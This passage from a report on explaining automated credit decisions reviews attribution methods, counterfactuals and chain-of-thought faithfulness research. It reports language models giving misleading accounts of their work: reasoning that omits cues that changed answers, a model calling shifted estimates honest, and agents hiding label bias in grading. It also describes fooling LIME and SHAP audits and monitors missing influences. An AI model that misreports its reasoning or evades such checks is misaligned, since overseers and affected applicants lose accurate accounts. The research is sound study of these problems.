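MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of input *k*, which measures how much the input typically varies between people. Dividing by it gives less weight to changes in inputs that vary widely. Adding up absolute differences also tends to produce answers that change only a few inputs.

The measure of distance can change the advice. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. One Black student had a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28. With a simple measure of distance, the student needed a grade average of 5.3, which is outside the expected range, to get an average prediction. With the measure above, the student needed an exam score of 33.5 and no change in grades. Both answers also changed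 the student's race to white, which showed that the network was biased.

The refused loan applicant's two counterfactuals, no missed payments (56 points) and an unflagged postcode (52 points), each change one yes-or-no input. If both changes count equally, the counterfactuals are equally far from the original application. Dividing each change by the input's median absolute deviation doesn't show which is closer, because that deviation is zero for any record that fewer than half of applicants have, and the formula would divide by zero. Someone at the lender has to decide which change counts as smaller.

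The lender has a reason to mention only the missed payments, because mentioning the postcode would invite awkward questions. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several counterfactuals, which would solve the problem here, but a large model may have too many to list. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) points out that even a single method can return several explanations for the same decision, so a company could pick whichever suits it.

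Neither of the applicant's counterfactuals offers recourse yet, since nobody can undo a missed payment and moving house could affect the applicant's job and expenses. The basic method ignores such connections because it treats inputs as independent. Wachter and colleagues defend this by arguing that causal models are hard to build and that people can use counterfactuals to look for errors in their data without one. The method is therefore better suited to contesting a wrong record than to planning what to do next.

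### Why methods disagree

The methods have already produced several accounts of one refusal, even though the scale has only two inputs:

| Method | Missed payments | Flagged postcode |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, all combinations weighted equally | −12 | −8 |
| LIME, narrow neighbourhood | −16 | −12 |
| Shapley values, compared with a clean record | −12 | −8 |
| Shapley values, compared with the average applicant | −6.5 | −7.5 |

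Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 said they had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. One described a refused loan where bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the 11 most important words. For images, agreement depended on the unit of comparison. LIME and SHAP agreed closely about patches of an image, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Two methods based on gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in each input, had a correlation of 0.001 when compared pixel by pixel. They also asked people who work with these methods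 how they would resolve such conflicts. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know.

*GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement between explanation methods to how they fill in missing inputs and how they credit inputs that act together. It also looks for groups of cases in which the methods agree. In the credit example, the choice of how to fill in missing inputs changed the Shapley values. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that attributions can differ even between models that make the same predictions. An applicant could therefore receive a faithful explanation that depends on which of several equally good models the lender happened to train.

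*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking method can fully avoid this when inputs are closely correlated. Suppose income and postcode carry almost the same information, so that one good model relies mainly on income and an equally good one mainly on postcode. A faithful ranking must put income first for one model and postcode first for the other, but a stable ranking must give both models the same order. A complete ranking can't leave the two inputs tied, so no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof, which the proof checker Lean has verified, suggests that lenders should sometimes report that two reasons are interchangeable instead of ranking them.

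### Hiding a biased model

A company can deliberately manipulate explanations. LIME and SHAP both run the model on altered cases, which often look unlike real ones. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) used this difference to build classifiers that discriminate against real people but not in the altered cases, so their explanations look harmless.

One attack on LIME and SHAP starts with a classifier that decides only by race or gender. It adds a second classifier that ignores both, and a detector trained to tell real cases from altered ones. The combined system sends real cases to the biased classifier and altered cases to the harmless one. Because LIME and SHAP test a model on altered cases, an auditor using them would mostly see the harmless behaviour.

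One test used German loan data and a classifier that decided by gender alone. After the manipulation, LIME's top reason in 91% of test cases was loan payments as a share of income, and SHAP's top reason was something other than gender in 85%. On US data about defendants, the same approach kept race out of the top rank in every LIME explanation and in 84% of SHAP explanations.

SHAP was somewhat harder to fool. When the harmless classifier used two decoy features instead of one, the manipulation removed race from first place in only 67% of the explanations for defendants. The systems built to fool SHAP matched the original biased classifier's decisions in only 75% to 91% of real cases, depending on the dataset, while those built to fool LIME matched them every time. Researchers are still looking for defences, and *SHLIME* (2025) revisits the same attack to counter it. Meanwhile, an auditor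 can compare decisions on real applications, where this kind of system has to make biased decisions to discriminate.

### Can an attribution predict the effect of a change?

An applicant who learns that income lowered their score can't in general conclude that earning more would raise it, even when nobody has manipulated the model. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for methods that are "complete" and "linear". Complete means that the attributions add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output. Linear means that, if a model simply adds up separate effects, each input's attribution depends only on its own effect. SHAP meets both conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's gradients along a path from the baseline to the case.

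Bilodeau and colleagues treat the question as a statistical test in which a user sees the attribution for income and must decide whether a small rise in income would raise or lower the model's output. The test has one success rate for models whose output would rise and another for models whose output would fall. The researchers prove that, in the worst case, these two rates add up to no more than 1, which a user could achieve by tossing a coin.

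The proof works because these attributions depend partly on how the model treats people unlike the applicant. For any attribution and any behaviour near the applicant, one can construct a model that has both by adjusting how it treats people less similar to the applicant. A higher income could help the applicant in one model and hurt them in another, yet income could have the same attribution in both.

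The theorem requires a flexible model, such as a neural network of reasonable size, and an input with more than a few possible values. It doesn't apply to linear models or to the lender's yes-or-no records. It concerns the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether the same problem arises in ordinary networks. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval, and changed inputs directly to see how the outputs responded. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. LIME and simple gradients did better on some of the tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on images.

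They suggest running the model many times instead. In their example, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect whether 5% changes to ten inputs can move the output by more than 1%, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. This assumes that the model's output can't change too abruptly. A lender with access to its own model can easily do this. If an applicant asks whether a higher income would help, the lender should change the income and look at the new score.

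### Testing faithfulness without human readers

Researchers use several functional tests of faithfulness, which need no human readers. In a deletion test, they remove the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and measure how much the output changes. In an insertion test, they start from a baseline and add those inputs back. If the explanation is faithful, the highest-ranked inputs should make the most difference. For the refused applicant, deleting the missed payments restores 16 points and deleting the postcode flag restores 12. Inserting them into a clean record takes away 8 and 4 points, respectively. Both tests support a ranking that puts missed payments first, so they would count against the Shapley values based on the average applicant, even though those values are correct for a different question.

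*FairFRESH* (2026) reports a deletion test on a system that recommends food to households. The researchers removed each component of the system and measured the benefit lost. This loss had a correlation of 0.76 with the components' Shapley values and 0.60 with their Banzhaf values, which give every combination of components equal weight. But the test removed components in the same way as the attribution calculation did, so it shows little more than that the two are consistent with each other.

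Deletion can also create unrealistic inputs, and the model's response to these may reveal little about how it handles real cases. An alternative, ROAR, removes the inputs that an explanation ranks as important from the data and retrains the model. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) reports that many popular methods ranked inputs no better than chance when tested this way. But retraining produces a different model from the one that made the decision, and outside auditors often lack the access needed to retrain.

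Randomisation tests check whether an explanation depends on the model at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied them to saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network. They replaced the network's trained parameters with random ones, layer by layer, and separately trained networks on images with shuffled labels. A useful map should change in both cases.

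Simple gradients and GradCAM passed. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM barely changed after the researchers destroyed what the network had learned. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. Its maps still showed the outline of a bird after several rounds of randomisation, but the pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original.

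Passing a sanity check shows only that an explanation is sensitive to the model, and later work found that the results depend on how the check is set up. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Guided Backpropagation passed a modified version of the check that used different tasks. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) notes that the results also depend on how researchers randomise the model's parameters.

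Another approach is to explain a model whose workings are already known. This can catch obvious errors, such as credit for an input that the model ignores. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that there is no true attribution to compare results with. On the lender's scale, for example, everyone can see the extra 8-point penalty for having both records, but the rule doesn't determine how to divide it between the records.

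Some researchers use human judgement as the standard instead. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* describes a benchmark in which seven saliency methods did significantly worse than radiologists on chest X-rays. That is a reason not to use the maps for diagnosis, but it doesn't prove they are unfaithful, because a faithful map should highlight the wrong part of the X-ray if the network used that part.

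Researchers can also test explanations by intervening inside a model. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) altered each of 116 features from a model's internal activity and compared the effects with SHAP's results. SHAP was moderately good at identifying which features mattered, with correlations of 0.26 to 0.28, but no better than chance at predicting the direction of their effects. Such an explanation could identify the right record without showing whether it helped or hurt the applicant.

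*The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* finds that tests of faithfulness give conflicting results on tabular data, which makes it difficult to choose between them. A provider that reports a faithfulness score should therefore say which test it used, what baseline it chose and how it removed inputs.

### Which methods suit the AI Act?

In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (April 2026), Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul tried to turn this literature into guidance for companies. They selected ten methods that each appeared in at least 10 of 30 recent surveys and rated them from 1 to 5 on seven properties, grouped under faithfulness, robustness (whether explanations stay stable and resist manipulation) and complexity (whether they are short or detailed enough for their purpose).

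A legal expert on the team worked out which properties each part of the AI Act requires. Mandatory properties have a weight of 1, preferable ones 0.75 and partly required ones 0.5. A method's score is the weighted average within each group, averaged across the groups. The ranking for Article 86, the right to an explanation, leaves out methods that can't explain single decisions after they are made.

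The methods scored for Article 86, based on the published ratings, include Anchors, which produces short if-then rules; RuleSHAP, which combines rules with Shapley values; and DiCE, which generates counterfactuals.

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Complexity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
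| DiCE | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP also ranked first for the information that providers must give deployers under Articles 13 and 14 (0.84) and for technical documentation (0.76). LIME ranked last for Article 86. The differences between Anchors, RuleSHAP and DiCE are too small to matter.

The ratings are the weakest part of the study. Sovrano and colleagues asked ChatGPT for initial ratings based on the literature, then reviewed and changed all of them, but they did not run the methods on a common set of models. The results are meaningful only as comparisons among these ten methods, and they say that a high score doesn't prove legal compliance. They found that changing the legal weights by up to 0.2 left the rankings intact, but this doesn't test whether the ratings are right.

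SHAP's ratings seem too high. Its top mark for faithfulness applies to exact Shapley values, but most software only estimates them. Bilodeau and colleagues also found that SHAP was close to useless for predicting what a change in an input would do. It received 4 out of 5 for resisting manipulation, although Slack and colleagues kept the real reason from ranking first in most of their tests. A lender could reasonably use SHAP to show how a score differs from a stated baseline, but it would need counterfactuals to tell applicants what would have led to approval.

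The study also includes readable models only as explanations of other models. A lender that followed the ranking would never compare SHAP with Rudin's recommendation to replace the unreadable model with a points scale.

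## Do language models and AI agents give true accounts of what they did?

A language model can write a convincing account of a procedure it never followed. If a lender uses one to assess applications, asking it to explain a refusal seems easier than using Shapley values or counterfactuals, and the reply will probably be short and easy to understand, as the CJEU requires. But the court also requires the explanation to describe the procedure "actually applied", and the model's reply may not do so.

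### Why a fluent account can be false

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word from the text so far. Developers first train it on large amounts of human writing, then adjust it to produce responses that people or automated graders rate highly. They don't normally check its explanations against the computation behind its answers at either stage, so an explanation that sounds right but is false can be rated as highly as a true one. A column in Mint, an Indian newspaper, calls AI models "masters of confabulation" for this reason.

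Suppose the lender's model refuses the applicant because of the postcode. If the lender then asks for reasons, the model may cite the missed payments, because refusal letters usually do. The missed payments are real and would justify some caution, so nothing in the explanation would look wrong.

A chain of thought is more likely to be faithful than an explanation written after the decision, because the model uses the chain of thought as input when it produces the answer. It may still be unfaithful, since something in the prompt can affect the answer without appearing in the reasoning.

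Outsiders often can't see the original chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of material an observer might have: the model's internal computation, the raw chain of thought, a summary of it released by the provider, and the explanation shown to users. Each step away from the computation can remove signs of doubt or make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. A refused applicant would normally see only the last of these.

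### Planting a cue

The standard test of a chain of thought works like this:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to a particular wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the answer the cue suggests.
4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the cue.

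Researchers don't need access to the model's internals for this, because comparing the two runs shows whether the cue made a difference.

Turpin and colleagues introduced the approach in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they used cues such as worked examples whose correct answers followed a positional pattern. These cues systematically changed models' answers to difficult reasoning questions, but their written reasoning didn't mention the cues.

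In 2025 Anthropic researchers tested two reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering. When a cue in the prompt changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Chains of thought that left out the cue tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long account may still be incomplete.

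Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, using 498 questions. The cues changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged them in 69.7% of these. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no strong relationship to model size. It also depended on the cue:

| What the cue said | Reasoning acknowledged it |
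|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| An expert believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question list this answer as correct | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the answer key without authorisation | 79.4% |

The results depend heavily on how researchers measure acknowledgement. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice Anthropic's figure, probably in part because Young's cues were more explicit. Young used a second classifier, which searched for key phrases and sent unclear cases to a panel of language models. With that classifier, the overall rate was 82.6% instead of 69.7%, and Qwen3.5-27B ranked first instead of seventh. A provider that reports a faithfulness rate should publish the cues and the classifier with it.

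Models' final answers leave out more than their chains of thought do. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared the two in 10,506 cases where a cue had changed the answer. Models mentioned the cue only in their reasoning in 55.4% of cases, only in their answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. A lender that passed on only the final answer would have left out the cue about two-thirds of the time.

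### Biases that nobody planted

Planted cues are becoming less informative because recent models often ignore them. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) instead tested whether models' own preferences affected their answers. Models had to estimate quantities such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold and to a bad cause if it was below. Half of the prompts swapped the two causes.

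The threshold was the model's median estimate without the bet, so a model that ignored the bet would land on the good side half the time. If *p* is the share of estimates on the good side, the bias is

bias = 2(*p* − 0.5)

About 90% of the estimates from each of Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro favoured the good cause, a score of about 0.8. For GPT-5.6, 58% did, a score of 0.16.

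Gemini 3.1 Pro and some Qwen models often wrote in their reasoning that they were aiming for the good donation, while Claude models often wrote that they were ignoring the bet. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 needed an estimate below 40 million to send money to the good cause. According to a summary of its reasoning, it started at 54 million and revised it to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, while repeatedly calling its estimates honest. The text would mislead anyone who took it literally, though a careful reader might become suspicious.

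Betley and colleagues warn against using these results to rank models, partly because they developed most of the tasks by testing Claude. They also examined raw chains of thought from Claude Opus 4.8 and found almost no acknowledgments of the bet's influence. The summaries sometimes included one even when the raw text did not, so a provider's summary can make a model's reasoning look more faithful than it is.

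The method estimates how many answers in a large group were biased, but it can't identify which ones. This limit matters to anyone disputing a single decision, because the method could show that the lender's model often gives false reasons without showing that this applicant received one.

### Legibility and coverage

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind think faithfulness is the wrong thing to measure for now, because nobody can interpret a model's internal computation well enough to compare it with the model's written reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* instead proposes measuring legibility, which is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage, which is whether the reasoning contains everything the person would need to reach the same answer. A language model scores each from 0 to 4.

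Their instructions to the scoring model include a question about a right triangle with legs of 3 and 4, where the correct final answer is 5:

| Reasoning before the answer | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Full derivation from Pythagoras' theorem | 4 | 4 |
| Full derivation in German, for a question in English | 0 | 4 |
| Only the last step, the square root of 25 | 4 | 2 |
| Full derivation, then an invented rule that gives 2.92 | 4 | 4 |

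Emmons and colleagues measured legibility and coverage in five models from 2025, using difficult questions that the models had answered correctly. The models' average scores were between 97% and 100% of the maximum for legibility and between 95% and 99% for coverage.

A high legibility score doesn't mean the reasoning is correct or relevant. Coverage doesn't show whether the model used the steps it wrote down, which is why the derivation that ends in an invented rule still gets full marks. Reasoning that lists missed payments, a low income and a short employment history could fully support a refusal, and score 4 for coverage, even if the lender's model would have approved the loan without the postcode flag. Emmons and colleagues say they aren't measuring faithfulness.

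A reader can also miss errors in reasoning that is complete and easy to follow. Li and colleagues gave a jury of three language models some computer code, another model's analysis of the code's security, and the correct answer. For one tested model's analyses, the jury's verdicts matched human judgements in 42% of cases, while labelling every analysis correct would have matched them in 53%. Across analyses from three tested models, the jury identified only 4 of the 34 incorrect ones.

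### Does hard work have to show?

Emmons and colleagues used only difficult questions because of an argument from earlier research. A model can answer an easy question without writing anything down, so its written reasoning may be only a justification. On a hard enough problem, it needs the written steps to reach the answer, much as most people need paper for long multiplication. Even incomplete reasoning could therefore reveal a plan to do something harmful, provided the plan was too complicated to carry out without writing.

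Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026) tested this in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* by giving models everyday choices, such as which flight to book, and including an irrelevant detail that made them change their choice. In one version, the detail was a single fact, for example that an airline's parent company had broken wage laws. In another, the researchers split the fact into a chain of statements scattered through the prompt and checked that models couldn't connect them without written reasoning.

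Another language model was told which detail to look for and checked the reasoning for signs that it had mattered. The monitor found such signs in 12% of switches when the detail was a single fact and in 51% when it was a chain. This supports the argument, but the monitor still missed about half of the chain cases. A model may have to write out the links in a chain, but it can do so without writing that they changed its choice. Duzan and Cooper Stickland also found that some ordinary developer instructions make such influences harder to detect.

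The argument is least useful for decisions like the refused loan. A model needs little reasoning to weigh a few records, so a postcode could easily affect the result without appearing in the text it writes. The argument is more relevant to checking whether a model has planned a complicated fraud.

### Can models report on themselves?

A model's account can be false because the model has no usable information about what influenced it, or because it has that information and omits it. Young cites work by Kadavath and colleagues showing that language models can predict whether they will answer a question correctly. They therefore have some information about their own abilities, but reporting what caused a particular answer is a different task.

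One way to test whether a model gives a true account of its output is to plant a known cause and check whether the model discloses it. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted text into a model's reasoning telling it to leave out something it would normally include. For a question where Einstein was an expected answer, the text gave either an extreme reason to omit him (hatred of humans) or a mild one (pseudo-scientific groups had misused his name). As the title indicates, the inserted text changed the output, but models didn't disclose its influence.

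*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examined whether models can recognise their own faulty logic. When shown its own answers in a separate session, Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged a clearly illogical step in all 13 where people had confirmed one. The researchers take such results as a sign that the strongest models are aware of these errors. But the model also flagged 40 of the other 56 answers, so it may have caught all 13 mainly because it flagged most answers.

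Betley and colleagues provide better evidence that models can omit relevant information they have. They asked models which leisure activities they preferred, then separately asked them to choose at random between two activities for a user. For GPT, Gemini and some Claude models, the supposedly random choices correlated with the stated preferences. The models mostly presented these choices as random, even though they could state their preferences when asked.

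Training has had mixed results in making models' stated reasoning more faithful. In Anthropic's 2025 study, rewarding models for correct answers made their reasoning somewhat more faithful, but the improvement soon levelled off. When training encouraged models to exploit cues for a higher score, the cues appeared in their stated reasoning less than 2% of the time. Wang and colleagues, cited by Young, narrowed the gap between stated and actual reasoning by training models for consistency.

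A developer who wants to reward true explanations must first know which ones are true. Betley and colleagues point out that their tasks have no single correct response and that one answer doesn't reveal a bias. The developer could instead reward text that looks complete, but Emmons and colleagues advise against training on their own scores because a measure tends to become unreliable once it is a target.

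### Agents get much of their information from tools

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, using software tools and choosing each action based on earlier results. A lender's agent might request a credit report, look up the postcode and then decide. The model would receive the postcode flag from a tool call instead of in the original request, which seems to make the flag less likely to appear in the model's reasoning.

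In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models clues to a person's preferences, such as their politics. The clues appeared either in the user's message or in a tool result, and were either plain summaries or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference. They checked whether the model's reasoning included a decision to tailor the answer, which is a stricter test than whether it mentioned the clue.

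All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the clue came from a tool, even though the wording was identical. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference. The main measure was

unrecorded influence = *f* × (1 − *r*)

Here *f* is the share of answers that follow the clue, and *r* is the share of those answers whose reasoning records the decision to follow it. If half of the answers follow the clue and the reasoning records the decision in 60% of those, the unrecorded influence is 20%. Unrecorded influence was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tool results than for messages, depending on the model.

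Telling models to attribute information to its source narrowed this gap for seven models and widened it for four. For four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models left the influence of users' messages unrecorded more often, which isn't really an improvement. These clues concerned personal preferences, so the rates may differ for credit records. But a lender can't assume that an agent's reasoning will mention everything the agent looked up.

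The same problem can affect people whose work an agent assesses. Betley and colleagues asked coding agents to grade texts labelled as the work of different language models, although one model had written them all. The agents gave higher scores to texts labelled with the names of more capable models, and their reports mostly gave no sign that the labels had affected the scores. An instruction to grade fairly removed the bias in Anthropic's Claude Code but not in OpenAI's Codex.

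### Explaining a sequence of actions

Explaining an agent also means explaining how one step led to another. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compares explanations of agents with those of static models, which turn one input into one output. For a static model that sorted job advertisements, feature attributions stayed fairly stable when the researchers slightly changed the text, with a rank correlation of 0.86. For a small neural network doing the same task, the correlation was 0.61.

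A language model checked complete logs of agents' actions and results for six kinds of fault, such as choosing the wrong tool or losing track of the current state of a task. In 50 airline customer-service tasks, agents lost track of the state in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. They succeeded in 38% of runs with this fault and 74% of runs without it.

The researchers then trained a simple model to predict success from the six faults and applied SHAP to it. This showed which faults mattered most across all runs, but not what went wrong in a particular run. Someone reading the log could find the step where, for example, the agent started using an outdated booking.

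The comparison is useful but small. In a second set of 33 web tasks, agents succeeded twice, which is too few to learn much about how successes differ from failures. The study's fault rates for the airline tasks also imply 31 successes, but it reports 28 elsewhere. A log records what an agent did but doesn't explain why the language model chose to do it.

### Who should be able to understand an agent?

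The 2026 Singapore Consensus is a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It comes with ten principles for managing the risks of agents. One of them, legibility, means representing an agent's plans, choice of tools and intermediate reasoning in terms that deployers, operators, users and "affected external parties" can understand. A separate principle, auditability, covers whether investigators can reconstruct what the agent did.

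This is broader than Emmons and colleagues' measure, which covers only whether a person can follow the text. It is also closer to moral legibility because it includes affected people, though it doesn't require that they be able to check or dispute the account.

The practical guidance gives affected people less than the definition suggests. Under this guidance, developers should make an agent's process comprehensible to reviewers, and deployers should decide which important decisions to flag to users, but nobody has the specific task of telling affected people anything. In the loan example, the user is the loan officer, so a lender could follow the guidance without giving the applicant an explanation.

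The Consensus mentions one proposal for what an explanation should contain, the Minimal Explanation Packet. It describes a bundle of plan summaries, tool inputs and outputs, and indicators of compliance with policy. Chaduvula and colleagues, who introduced the packet, define it as an explanation, the evidence behind it and "verification signals" that show how reliable it is. The difference matters because an agent can comply with every policy and still give a false account of its decision. A packet for the refused loan could include both (the results are invented):

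| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Plan summary | Get the credit report, look up the postcode, decide |
| Tool inputs and outputs | The credit report shows missed payments; the postcode lookup returns "flagged" |
| Compliance indicators | The agent used only approved data sources |
| Verification signal | The agent refuses the loan in 9 of 10 reruns with the flag and 2 of 10 without it |

The verification signal applies the planted-cue test to one person's case. It doesn't depend on what the model writes about itself, and it would show that a letter mentioning only the missed payments was incomplete. The test requires repeating each run because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt.

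A columnist in Mint proposes requiring proof of performance from AI systems instead of explanations. Operators would set limits that a system must never cross, monitor it continuously and step in when it reaches a limit. The columnist argues that this is especially necessary for networks of agents, where no single agent's account can explain the joint result. Such limits would help a regulator prevent serious harm, but a lender could respect all of them and still refuse an applicant because of their postcode.

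Reruns would give the applicant something more specific to dispute. To allow them, the lender would have to keep the original prompt, the tool results and access to the same version of the model, because a rerun on an updated model might not show how the original decision came about.

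## What can be read from inside a model?

A lender can rerun its model without the postcode flag and see whether the decision changes. This is harder when the model has inferred something the application never states, such as the applicant's gender, because there is no entry to delete. Researchers can often find such information by studying the model's internal computation, but they need a separate experiment to show that it affected a decision.

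### Activations and how to test them

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each one into a long list of numbers. The list passes through dozens of layers. Each layer uses the list to calculate an update and adds it to the running total, which researchers call the residual stream. The numbers a model computes for a particular input are its activations. Unlike the model's parameters, they differ from one applicant to the next.

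A list of activations can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Concepts often correspond to directions in this space, so that text with more of the concept lies further along the direction. Researchers test what a direction does with three kinds of experiment:

- Ablation removes something from the activations, for instance by setting a direction to zero.
- Patching copies activations from the model's run on one input into its run on another.
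- Steering pushes the activations along a direction by a chosen amount.

### Probes

Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains the simplest method with a model that has three neurons. If their average activations for text about cats are 0.8, 0 and 0.35, the line from zero to that point gives a direction for cats. In practice, researchers usually subtract the average for some contrasting text:

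*v* = average activations with the concept − average activations without it

They then score new text with a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by the matching number in *v* and adds up the results. Other probes learn *v* from labelled examples, much as a credit model learns its weights.

An auditor could build a gender probe from the model's activations on loan applications with the names and titles removed. If the probe's scores separated men from women among new applicants, the activations would contain information about gender, but the model might not use it when deciding on loans. To find out, the auditor would have to ablate or patch the probe's direction and see whether decisions changed.

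### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only the concepts somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to break activations into parts without any labels. It approximates the activations *h* as

ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each *d* is a fixed direction, each *f* is the strength of that direction in the current text, and *b* is a constant. Researchers call these parts features. The basic version learns them by minimising

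‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises differences between the real activations and the approximation. Feature strengths can't be negative, and the second term penalises their total so that only a few features are active at once. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse approximation. Researchers then name each feature after the kind of text that activates it most.

In 2024 Anthropic used this method to find millions of features in its Claude Sonnet model. According to TIME's *Artificial Intelligence Is a 'Black Box.' Maybe Not For Long*, some represented bias, fraud and manipulation. The model wrote code with a security flaw when researchers strengthened a feature for unsafe code, and harmless code when they suppressed it.

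The method has since disappointed many researchers. Astral Codex Ten reports that different teams got different features from the same model, and that a feature named "God" might respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text. For practical tasks such as lie detection, features generally did no better than simpler methods.

A feature's name is a claim about when the feature is active. Ablation, which removes the feature, can support the further claim that the model needs it, if the expected behaviour changes and little else does.

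### Circuit tracing

Circuit tracing tries to show how features led to a particular output:

1. Run the model on one prompt and record the active features.
2. Estimate how much each feature contributed to later features and to the output.
3. Discard the weak connections, which leaves a graph of the main steps.
4. Suppress or replace a feature in the graph and check that the later steps change as predicted.

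Circuit tracing supports the claim that a model reached a particular output by a particular route, and the interventions in the last step confirm it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They found, for example, that before the model wrote any of a couplet's second line, it represented possible rhymes for the end of that line.

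Circuit tracing can also show why a model's report of its own actions is incomplete. Anthropic researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491, told it to use a calculation tool, and rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a graph in which features for "ends in 91" were already active while the model read the question. These features outweighed the one for the tool's result.

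*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's 2025 summary of its research, estimates that a person needs a few hours to understand the circuits a model uses on a prompt of only tens of words. A loan application with a credit report attached would be much longer.

### Steering shows control, not use

Steering changes activations according to

h′ = h + αv

where α sets the size of the push. If steering along a "risky applicant" direction makes the lender's model refuse more loans, then the direction can control the decision. But the model may not normally rely on it, because a large push can produce activations that no real application would.

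*Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) demonstrates the problem using a published feature from the small model Gemma 2 2B. The feature is more active when a question names a person, film, city or song the model doesn't know. Strong steering raised the share of such questions that the model declined to answer from 33% to 79%. Che and Li then set the feature, at the name only, to a high value that it also reaches on ordinary questions. The share rose by 1.5 percentage points, which could have been chance. Setting the feature above its natural range at the same place raised the share by 12 points.

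Che and Li recommend testing a feature with values that occur naturally in pairs of matched inputs. Installation copies the feature's value from an input that shows the behaviour into one that doesn't, to test whether the feature is enough to produce the behaviour. Removal copies the value in the other direction, to test whether the model depends on the feature. They report both results as a share of the natural difference between the two groups of inputs.

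Suppose a lender's language model refuses 60% of applications with a flagged postcode and 20% of matched applications without one, a difference of 40 points. Installing the "flagged" value in the second group raises its refusals to 30%, so installation scores 10/40, or 0.25. Removing the value from the first group lowers its refusals to 36%, so removal scores 24/40, or 0.6. The model would depend heavily on the feature, even though installing it alone added few refusals.

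A third test, "rescue", disturbs an earlier part of the model, restores the feature later on, and measures how much of the behaviour returns.

| What Che and Li tested | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 147 features for matching verbs to subjects, Pythia-70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Direction for unknown names, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Direction for unknown names, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
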